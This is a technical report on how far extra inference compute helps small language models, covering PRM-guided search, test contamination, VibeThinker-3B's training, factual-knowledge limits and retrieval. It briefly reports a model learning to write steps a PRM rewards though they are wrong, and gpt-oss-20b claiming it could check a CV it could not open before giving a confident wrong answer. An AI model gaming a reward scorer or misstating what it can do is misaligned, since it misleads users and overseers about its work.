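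Even a matching generator and PRM may gain nothing from step-by-step search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) combined Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with Alibaba's 7B PRM on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more tokens. Majority vote got 71.4%. At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8% of the problems, so the PRM sometimes failed to pick a correct solution that the generator had found.

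Cinquin and colleagues then measured how well the PRM's scores predicted whether a solution would turn out correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search relies on those early scores, whereas best-of-N can use the final one. The scores were also less reliable on problems unlike those in GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM was trained on, so the search is likely to help less on unusual problems than the benchmarks suggest.

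This makes it risky to judge a search by the scores it achieves. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) describes a method in which a model writes several partial solutions and finishes each one a few times. The program uses the highest scores from each partial solution to predict how well the best of many further attempts would score, then uses the rest of the compute budget on the most promising one. This finds solutions with higher reward scores than best-of-N does for the same budget, but whether more of them are correct depends on the reward model.

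### Test questions in the training data

MATH was public for years before developers trained these models, so some models may have memorized its questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench questions released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any question exactly.

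The general Qwen2.5-7B had memorised less, completing 21.2% of the MATH-500 questions. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 questions from 2024, which were public before its release, and none from 2025.

This casts doubt on comparisons between model families. Qwen2.5-0.5B with a PRM scored five points higher than Llama 3.1 405B on MATH-500, but it solved three AIME problems while the Llama model solved seven. Memorised questions could explain part of that reversal, although AIME is also harder and Wu and colleagues did not test the 0.5B model. The Llama results are more reliable because the Llama generator showed little sign of memorisation. But the best PRMs for the Llama models were built from Qwen2.5-Math, and a PRM that has memorised an answer could recognise it in another model's solution. None of these studies tested for that.

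Contamination does not explain why search raises a given model's score, because the model's training data is the same with or without search. But contamination may make the gain larger than it would be on new questions, if search helps the model produce an answer it partly memorized.

### Models that already reason at length

All but one of the small models in the first table write short solutions. Many newer ones are trained to reason at length, and they check and revise their own steps without a separate scorer. DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards for final answers and format, and no PRM. One reason, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is that a model can learn to write steps that a PRM scores highly even though they aren't correct.

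The broadest test of search on such models had discouraging results. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared beam search with majority vote on six reasoning models and two ordinary ones. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-32B scored 60.0% with eight beams and 80.0% with a majority vote over eight answers. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% with beam search and 90.0% with majority vote, and beam search used slightly more tokens. Widening the beam left accuracy flat or lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend majority vote for every kind of model they tested when compute is plentiful.

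However, their beam search did not use a PRM. It kept the partial solutions that the model itself assigned the highest probability, and probable text can be wrong. The result is evidence against wide beams without a scorer, but it doesn't show whether a good scorer would help. Also, none of the models they list was small.

Two results suggest that a scorer can help small reasoning models. Liu and colleagues raised the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 from 63.3% to 83.3% on AIME 2024, a gain of six problems, but they don't report a majority-vote score. *Value-Guided Search* (2025) trained a 1.5B model on 2.5 million reasoning traces to predict, from any point in a trace, whether it would succeed. This scorer chose among blocks of text written by the 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1, and a weighted majority vote over the finished answers selected the final answer. With 64 attempts per problem, the system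 averaged 45.7% on four recent competitions, level with OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium setting. It beat both majority vote and best-of-N, and needed far fewer FLOP than majority vote to reach the same accuracy.

That scorer was no larger than the generator and had trained on long reasoning traces, so two of the objections to the 1B result don't apply. But it required a large new data set, and the generator had learned from R1. More recently, *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (August 2026) moves compute between whole "thoughts" as they develop, within a fixed hardware limit.

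## VibeThinker-3B: long reasoning trained into a small model

Developers can also train a small model to try an approach, check it and start again within one long reasoning trace. In June 2026 the Chinese social-media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, which averages 94.3% on the 2026 AIME with one attempt per problem, compared with 94.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training, which drew on stronger models. Its account suggests that this training raised the score more than extra attempts do.

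### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

A small model can learn long reasoning through distillation. A developer collects reasoning traces from a stronger model, the teacher, keeps those that end in a correct answer, and trains the small model to predict each next token in them. DeepSeek set the precedent for teaching long reasoning this way in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5B to 70B parameters, on 800,000 samples of up to 32,768 tokens each. The models went through the samples two or three times.

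Reinforcement learning needs only problems whose answers a program can check, not traces from a teacher. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The algorithm then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. This seriously limits small models, which rarely solve contest problems before they have learned to reason at length, and it is one reason developers usually start with imitation.

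VibeThinker-3B uses both distillation and reinforcement learning, and the evidence on which works better is mixed. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites DeepSeek's finding that a distilled 32B model averaged 71.6 across several benchmarks, while one trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.5. Mistral found a much smaller difference with a 24B model, 60.7 against 58.9. Reinforcement learning from a base model also takes several to tens of times as many GPUs and as much time, according to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025). But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did better at sizes from 0.5B to 32B, averaging 93.6% at 32B against 91.4% for distillation. Another 32B model trained by reinforcement learning averaged only 85.1%, possibly because its practice questions were too easy, so the choice of problems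 may matter as much as the choice of method.

### The training pipeline

Xu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, from the family of programming models that Galanti and colleagues used in their retry experiments. They took math problems with reliable answers and programming problems with reliable tests, then rewrote and combined them to make new ones. Teacher models, which the paper does not name, answered each new problem several times, and the most common answer became its label. The researchers kept several different solutions to each problem and removed repetitive text, badly posed questions, traces with wrong answers and anything that shared strings of words with the test sets.

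The first stage of fine-tuning made five passes over all of the data, and the second made two passes over a hard subset. That subset contained only traces of at least 5,000 tokens, on problems that the earlier VibeThinker-1.5B had failed at least six times out of eight.

During fine-tuning, the researchers saved versions of the model and measured each one's coverage in each subject, meaning how many valid solutions it found over many attempts. They picked the versions with the highest coverage, even if another version was more accurate on a single attempt, and merged their parameters into one model. They reasoned that reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model already writes some of the time. In effect, reinforcement learning turns coverage into single-attempt accuracy. The developer does the repeated sampling once, during training, so users don't have to do it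 for every question.

Reinforcement learning covered mathematics, then programming, then science. Before each stage, the researchers dropped the problems that the model always or never solved. Their algorithm also gives more weight to problems that it solves about half the time. If p is the share of correct answers in a group, the weight is

w = exp(−γD), with D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5),

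where γ controls how quickly the weight falls. With γ = 1, a problem that the model solves in five of ten attempts has a weight of 1, and one that it solves in nine of ten has a weight of 0.69.

Answers in this phase could be up to 64,000 tokens long. For the 1.5B model, the researchers had saved compute by starting with a limit of 16,000 and later raising it to 32,000. When they tried a low starting limit on the 3B model, it learned to cut its reasoning short and did not fully recover after they raised the limit. They suspect that the 1.5B model's long traces contained a lot of useless text that the limit removed, while the 3B model's traces were already good.

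After the model had learned to solve the mathematics problems, another round of training encouraged shorter solutions. It changed only the rewards for correct answers. Each correct answer of length L has a brevity score s = 1/L, and its reward becomes

1 + 0.2 × (s − average s) / (largest distance of any s from the average).

If two correct answers are 10,000 and 30,000 tokens long, their rewards become 1.2 and 0.8. The average stays at 1, and a short wrong answer still gets no reward.

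Training on one subject after another can erase some of what a model learned earlier. The researchers therefore collected correct traces from the versions saved after the mathematics, programming and science stages and fine-tuned a single model on the combined set, a step they call self-distillation. They favoured traces to which this model still gave a fairly low probability, since it had more to learn from those, and left out extreme cases that were likely to contain errors. A final round of reinforcement learning taught the model to follow instructions about format and content.

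### Scores with a single attempt

Xu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and let each answer run up to the model's maximum length. Each score is an average over separate attempts, with 64 for most mathematics tests, 16 for IMO-AnswerBench and eight for programming. HMMT is a school competition run by Harvard and MIT students, IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OJBench contains contest programming problems.

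| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3% | 89.3% | 76.4% | 80.2% | 38.6% |
| with claim-level scaling | 3B | 97.1% | 95.4% | 80.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0% | 73.8% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 23.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 93.2% | 90.0% | 75.6% | 81.9% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2% | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 48.4% |
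| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8% | 97.9% | 82.5% | 85.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 93.3% | 95.4% | 81.8% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7% | 97.5% | 83.1% | 87.4% | 58.8% |

The 3B model is far ahead of Qwen3.5-4B on every test in the table. It comes closest to the largest models on AIME, but that test has become too easy to separate them. The five large models score within about four points of each other, or little more than one problem. On HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench, the 3B model trails GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by five to nine points, and on OJBench by 16 to 20. It also falls well behind on GPQA-Diamond, the science test. The researchers attribute this to facts needing more parameters than reasoning does.

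Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the other models' scores come from their developers' reports and public leaderboards, so the test conditions may differ. For example, *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the 1.5B model, warns that "LiveCodeBench v6" can mean either 131 problems from February to May 2025 or 454 problems going back to August 2024. Scores are usually higher on the longer list, so a difference of a point or two on this benchmark means little.

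The researchers also tested the model on newer programming problems, 32 in all, from eight LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The model wrote four Python programs for each problem, and LeetCode's hidden tests accepted 123 of the 128 submissions, or 96.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex had 128 accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro 127, Gemini 3 Flash 124, GPT-5.2 122, Claude Opus 4.6 111 and GLM-5 98.

Four of the small model's five failures came from one contest, in which it passed 12 times out of 16. Seven of the other models got the same result there, so all eight probably failed the same hard problem on every attempt. With so few hard problems, the test cannot rank the top models. The order is also odd further down, where GLM-5 is almost 20 points behind VibeThinker-3B despite being five points ahead of it on LiveCodeBench. The paper does not report how long the larger models could reason in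 the LeetCode test, and a tighter limit could explain part of that reversal.

### Claim-level scaling step by step

The 97.1% on AIME comes from a method that Xu and colleagues call claim-level reliability assessment. Like majority vote, it draws many answers to the same problem, but the votes do not all count equally:

1. The model writes 32 complete solutions, with the same sampling settings as before.
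2. From each solution, the model extracts the final answer and five claims on which the solution depends, such as an intermediate result.
3. The model tries to confirm or refute each claim, and marks it 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not.
4. A program calculates the share of the five claims that hold and raises it to the fifth power. This is the solution's reliability.
5. The program groups the solutions by final answer, adds up the reliabilities in each group and returns the answer with the highest total.

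Raising the fraction of claims that hold to the fifth power means that a single refuted claim greatly reduces a solution's weight. A solution whose five claims all hold counts as a full vote. One refuted claim reduces this to 0.8⁵, or 0.33 of a vote, and two reduce it to 0.08. Suppose three solutions give the answer 204, each with one refuted claim, and one solution gives 210 with none. A majority vote would return 204, but the weighted totals are 0.98 for 204 and 1.00 for 210, so the program returns 210.

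VibeThinker-3B checks its own claims, so it avoids the main objection to the 1B model that beat Llama 3.1 405B, which is that the 1B model relied on a larger scorer. Checking five short claims also takes fewer tokens than rereading a long trace. But the model may accept a false claim for the same reason it made the claim.

Across five mathematics tests, the method added between 2.8 and 6.1 points. The gain on AIME 2026 is less than one problem out of 30. The gain of 4.2 points on IMO-AnswerBench is about 17 problems, which is better evidence that the method works. However, the paper gives no majority-vote score for the same 32 solutions, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from checking claims and how much from having more solutions. The large models in the table also had only one attempt each, and on HMMT both GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still scored higher than the small model did with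 32.

### What inference adds and what training added

The 94.3% AIME score already depends on a lot of inference, because the model reasons at length before each answer. The 2.8-point difference between the two AIME scores measures only the value of 31 more solutions and the checks on their claims, so the scores don't separate the contribution of training from that of inference.

The developers have not published a test of the same model with different limits on length, which would be needed to measure the value of the long trace itself. The model also has no short-answer mode to compare with, since the developers say on Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, that it only works in thinking mode. They have not published average answer lengths for the benchmarks. When a user complained that the model often ran out of tokens before it finished thinking, WeiboAI, the developers' account on the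 site, suggested a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens for hard logic problems. So the traces remain long even after the training that shortened them, and a user who cannot generate that many tokens may get no answer.

A 60,000-token trace takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by the 2N rule. Attention to earlier tokens adds roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ for a model of this shape, for a total of about 9 × 10¹⁴. DeepSeek V3.2 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so by the 2N rule it could write some 12,000 tokens with the same compute. Claim-level scaling needs 32 such traces, which take as much compute as almost 400,000 tokens from the larger model.

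The 1.5B predecessor gives a better idea of what training added, because DeepSeek had used the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for the smallest of its distilled models. Xu and colleagues list these scores:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model | 6.7% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.5% | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 80.3% | 74.4% | 50.4% |
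| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 79.8% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

Both small reasoning models write long traces, and VibeThinker-1.5B could use up to 40,000 tokens per answer. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 52-point gap between them on AIME 2025. Most of the gap probably comes from better training data and from reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek did not apply to its distilled models. Long traces are still necessary, but a model has to learn how to use them.

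Raschka notes that the 3B paper has no controlled tests of each training stage, so nobody can say how much of the model's performance came from the synthetic problems, the weighting of problems by difficulty, the shortening of traces or the self-distillation.

### The compute behind the model

VibeThinker-1.5B is well known for its low training cost. Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 3,900 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $7,800 to rent. They give 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000 for the same stages of DeepSeek-R1. They have not published a figure for the 3B model.

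The $7,800 covers only the last part of the training. An H800 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so 3,900 GPU hours come to no more than 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. Alibaba had already used far more compute to train the base model.

The same is true of the 3B model, and here the published token counts allow an estimate. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5.5 trillion tokens, according to Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*. By the 6ND rule, that takes

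6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1 × 10²³ FLOP.

But this training started from an existing general Qwen2.5 model. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that the Qwen2.5 family was trained on 18 trillion tokens. If that figure holds for the 3B size, the earlier training took another 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to about 4.2 × 10²³. At $2 an hour per chip, with the chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, all of this training would cost about $600,000. That is a small sum for a large company, but roughly 75 times what the Weibo team spent on the 1.5B model.

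The teachers' training compute comes on top of this, and its size is unknown because the teachers are unknown. WeiboAI describes the data as public datasets that the team filtered, checked and extended with synthetic material. The team has released neither the data nor the code for reinforcement learning, and has given no date for doing so. When a user asked why the model introduced itself as DeepSeek, WeiboAI replied that some of the mathematical reasoning traces came from open datasets on the internet, which could contain output from various sources. DeepSeek models therefore probably wrote some of the traces, although the team has not confirmed it.

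As with the 4B theorem prover, a small team can download the base model and the public traces for free only because others paid for the large models used to make them. VibeThinker-3B is therefore not evidence that a small developer could have reached these scores alone.

### The charge of training towards the tests

Soon after the release, a user on the model's page asked whether it had been overfitted to the test sets. WeiboAI denied this, saying it had removed test questions from the training data and tested the model on recent LeetCode contests that the model had not seen. It invited anyone with a specific case of contamination to post it.

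There is some reason to suspect memorisation of test questions. According to Hui and colleagues, the training data for Qwen2.5-Coder included the mathematical texts used for Qwen2.5-Math. Wu, Zhang and colleagues had found signs that the 7B model in the Qwen2.5-Math family had memorised many MATH-500 questions. Xu and colleagues answered this objection in the paper on the 1.5B model. They argue that its base model could not have memorised the 2025 contests because it came out in September 2024. They add that other models built on the same base do badly on AIME 2024, which would be surprising if the base model had memorised the answers.

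That argument covers the base model but not the data the team added later. VibeThinker-1.5B came out in November 2025, months after the answers to AIME 2025 were public, and the 3B model came out months after AIME 2026. The protection against leaks at this stage is the filter, which for the 1.5B model removed training examples that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question. A reworded or translated question could get through. The 3B pipeline also rewrites its source problems, so a test question among them might no longer match the original when the filter ran.

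The LeetCode contests are therefore the best evidence against memorisation. The last one took place about two weeks before the paper came out. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports that training finished before the contests began, although the paper gives no end date. If The Decoder is right, the model cannot have seen these problems, and leaked answers could hardly explain its 123 accepted submissions out of 128.

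A model can also be trained towards a type of test without having seen the questions. VibeThinker-3B practised mainly on contest problems with checkable answers, and most of its best results are on problems of that kind. One user tried it on a slightly different task, 80 small ZebraLogic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues which person has which attributes. According to results posted on WeiboAI's page, the full-precision model got 54 puzzles (68%) right on the first try, using about 7,000 tokens per puzzle on average. It reached 85% after repeated requests to correct the format of its answers, with three answers that it never managed to format counted as correct. A compressed version of Qwen3.5-4B did about as well, even though the uncompressed version trails VibeThinker-3B by ten points on AIME 2026.

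The user concluded that the model was nowhere near the frontier in logical reasoning. One person's test of 80 puzzles is weak evidence, and some of the first-try failures may have been formatting errors. But logic puzzles need almost no outside knowledge, so a lack of stored facts cannot explain the result. The developers recommend the model for mathematics, programming and science questions with checkable answers. Raschka notes that they also say they did not train it to use tools or work as a programming agent.

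## Facts a small model does not hold

Missing facts could not explain VibeThinker-3B's mistakes on logic puzzles, but many ordinary questions depend on facts. A model can answer such a question if its weights store the answer or other facts that imply it. Otherwise it has to guess, however long it reasons.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses invented biographies as training data, and these show the difference between facts a model can work out and facts it must store. One describes Anya Briar Forger, who was born on 2 October 1996 and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Everyone in the data works in the city where their employer has its headquarters. A model that has stored Forger's employer and the location of Meta's headquarters can therefore work out the city where she works, but not her birthday, which Allen-Zhu and Li drew at random.

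Extra attempts don't help either. If a model has stored nothing about someone's birthday and guesses evenly among 365 days, a thousand attempts have a 94% chance of including the right date. But no date stands out, so neither a vote nor the model's own judgement can pick the right one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) uses information theory to argue more generally that reasoning with fixed weights only processes what the weights already contain, so it cannot add information about the answer.

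### How many facts fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li used random biographies because they could calculate exactly how much information each one contains. A fact with n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits, so a birth date, with 67,200 possible values, takes 16.0 bits. The birth city takes 7.6 bits, the university 8.2, the subject 6.6, the employer 8.0 and the pronoun 1, for a total of about 48 bits per person. The working city adds no bits because the employer determines it.

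They trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million biographies and calculated, from each model's accuracy, how many bits it must have stored. After enough training, the result was about 2 bits per parameter across sizes and designs. That gives these upper bounds:

- 3B model: 2 × (3 × 10⁹) = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 125 million biographies
- 300B model: 2 × (3 × 10¹¹) = 6 × 10¹¹ bits, or about 12.5 billion biographies

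These counts leave out the bits needed for people's names. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a 7B model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a higher estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the bound for the 3B model to 10.8 billion bits.

Real models probably store far less. A model reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, it stored 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts at 100 exposures fell by another factor of 20. At that rate, a 3B model would hold 150 million bits, or about three million biographies. Putting a marker before the useful text, similar to the web address of a Wikipedia page, reduced the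 loss to a factor of two. The bound also assumes that every parameter stores facts, but a model needs some parameters for grammar and reasoning.

Compression can also reduce how much knowledge a model can store. Storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but using 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. The one-bit model that Galanti and colleagues tested kept nearly all its coverage on programming tasks, but they did not test its recall of facts.

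Li measured how factual recall depends on model size, using about 1,300 questions that range from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points to the score. A 300B model would therefore score about 32 points higher than a 3B model. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than the parameters active per token, so these designs reduce the compute needed to answer factual questions, but not the memory.

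At a given size, newer models did barely better than older ones. Scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge had become denser as fast as some researchers report for reasoning.

Part of the relationship with size comes from how Li built the test. Li ranked questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. The scoring also gives no credit for "I don't know", which could hide some improvement if newer models decline to answer more often.

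### Longer reasoning on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues varied how long 14 models reasoned without search tools, from open 7B and 8B models to GPT-5. They used three benchmarks: SimpleQA, with short questions on many subjects; FACTS Parametric, with questions that reflect real users' interests; and FRAMES, with questions whose answers combine several facts. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. They lengthened the reasoning through each model's own settings or, for the small open models, by adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

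Accuracy mostly stayed the same when models reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy on any benchmark. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their token limit rose from 256 to 1,024, because the lower limit had often cut their reasoning off. Raising the limit to 2,048 brought no further gain.

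The share of questions answered wrongly changed much more. On SimpleQA the largest changes were:

| Model | Change in reasoning length | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | more than 8 times | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | from 300 to 3,300 tokens | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | more than 8 times | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | more than 8 times | up 9 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | from 530 to 1,580 tokens | down more than 12 points |

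The 7B and 8B models showed no consistent trend in either accuracy or wrong answers.

Most of these changes came from how often a model answered instead of declining. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at lower effort. In one trace, it guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", wrote that it could check his CV, though it had no way to open it, and ended up fairly sure of a wrong answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved mainly by declining more often. Of its wrong answers that disappeared, 89% were replaced by declining to answer and only 11% by correct answers.

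### Stored facts that are hard to recall

Some reasoning can still be better than none. In Li's test, turning on reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 models, about as much as making a model 1.4 times larger. The gain disappeared on the most obscure questions.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated facts that a model has stored but fails to recall from facts it lacks. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original text up to the point where each fact appears. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it without reasoning, and as known only if the model could also usually answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of these questions reversed the fact, for example asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis first played.

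In models trained to reason, such as GPT-5, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. It produced at most 20% of the facts that did not appear to be stored, and some of those may have been guesses or facts that the storage test missed. The larger problem for small models is that they never stored many of the facts. The 1B version of Google's Gemma 3 lacked 85% of them, so even perfect recall would let it answer only about 15%. The 27B version lacked 23%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95%.

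Experiments in *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) suggest that reasoning helps with simple facts partly because it adds computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Repeating the sentence worked better than writing it once, although on this benchmark the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

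Second, related facts in the trace make the answer easier for the model to recall. When the researchers extracted those facts, removed statements that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off, most of the gain in coverage remained. But the model writes these facts itself, and traces containing invented facts ended in wrong answers more often.

### The Compression-Coverage Hypothesis

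Based on VibeThinker-3B, Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning with checkable answers can be compressed into a small model because it relies on a few reusable operations, such as searching, testing constraints and correcting errors. Factual knowledge and general competence, in their view, need many more parameters because they require coverage of many separate facts, concepts and unusual situations.

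Two results on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test and the paper's only knowledge benchmark, fit the hypothesis. VibeThinker-3B equals DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME 2026, but on GPQA-Diamond it scores 70.2%, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claim-level scaling, which weighs 32 solutions by checking their main claims, removed about half of the model's errors on AIME 2026 but only 9% of those on GPQA-Diamond.

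However, Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2% on the same test, and Microsoft's 14B Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scores 81.9%. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, scores 75.0%. Size therefore explains only part of VibeThinker-3B's deficit. Starting with a programming model and training mainly on contest problems may explain some of the rest. GPQA-Diamond also tests reasoning, not just facts. Li's results are better evidence that knowledge needs parameters, because Li chose questions whose answers a model cannot derive.

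Current small models' scores on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, add some evidence. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong ones lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, scores −2, according to Artificial Analysis' December 2026 article on the model. It uses 2.77 billion parameters per token but stores 15 billion, so it is somewhat above the usual small range. Two larger models scored lower, Qwen3.8 27B at −6 and the 36B K2 Horizon MoVA at −11.

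A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat all three, so their order doesn't mean that the 15B model holds more facts. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30 on an earlier version of the test. It still concluded that models below 32B could not close the knowledge gap "with reasoning effort alone".

MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scores 11 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and writes an average of 84,000 tokens per task. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives three-quarters of the index's weight to office work, programming and science tasks, most of which supply documents, code or tools. Even if all 11 points came from those tasks, the model would average only about 15% on them, so a shortage of stored facts is unlikely to be the whole reason for the low score.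 The hypothesis allows for this by grouping general competence with knowledge, but that makes it hard to refute, because almost any low score outside contest-style problems would fit.

### Details missed in a picture

Images raise a similar problem, because reasoning in text cannot recover a detail the model missed in the picture. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) tested 13 models that accept images, with nine ways of using extra inference. Here are the results for three of the models, answering either directly or after a prompt to think step by step. LogicVista and WeMath test reasoning about images, while RealWorldQA tests perception of everyday scenes.

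| Model | Method | LogicVista | WeMath | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | direct | 32.6% | 35.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | step by step | 38.0% | 55.9% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | direct | 40.9% | 58.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | step by step | 57.6% | 71.6% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | direct | 44.4% | 66.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | step by step | 66.5% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

With step-by-step reasoning, the 4B model beat the 32B model's direct answers on both reasoning tests, but the 32B model was well ahead again when it also used reasoning. All three models did worse on RealWorldQA. Sammani and colleagues found that a model uses the image mainly at the start of its answer and then relies increasingly on its own text, so an early mistake can persist.

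Step-by-step reasoning did not hurt every model in the family. It raised the 8B model's score on RealWorldQA by 2.5 points, and a majority vote over several reasoned answers brought the 4B and 32B models slightly above the scores they got by answering directly.

### Looking facts up

The strongest counterargument is that a small model doesn't need to store facts it can look up. Search adds information that the weights lack, which more reasoning cannot do, and it takes little storage or compute. Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words. At six bytes a word, that is 27 GB of plain text, which fits on an ordinary disk. By the 2N rule, a 3B model uses 6 × 10¹³ FLOP to read 10,000 tokens of search results, the same compute a 300B model uses to write 100 tokens.

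Some evidence suggests that search can make up for missing facts. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts where the models' own memory failed. The 9B theorem prover by Zhu and colleagues could search Lean's mathematical library, but it could also test and revise its proofs, so we can't tell how much search contributed to its high score. None of these experiments compares a small model that has search with a large one that lacks it, so they don't show how much of the factual gap search would close.

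The model also has to recognise when it needs to search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, warn that models that judge their own knowledge poorly may call tools unnecessarily and fail to use them when needed. Longer reasoning could make this worse. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned its way to a wrong answer about the researcher's honour, a system that searches only when the model is unsure might never have checked that answer.

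Small models can at least learn to decline questions they cannot answer. When LFM3-1.7B does not answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it gives a wrong answer only 8% of the time, one of the lowest rates of any model. A system could run a search when the model declines. VibeThinker-3B would need more training first, since its developers did not train it to use tools.

Finding a page is also easier than judging whether it answers the question. Artificial Analysis reports that experts with PhDs score 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. Those results are for people, but a small model with a search tool would face the same difficulty on specialist questions, where it has to know which facts to look for and how they apply.

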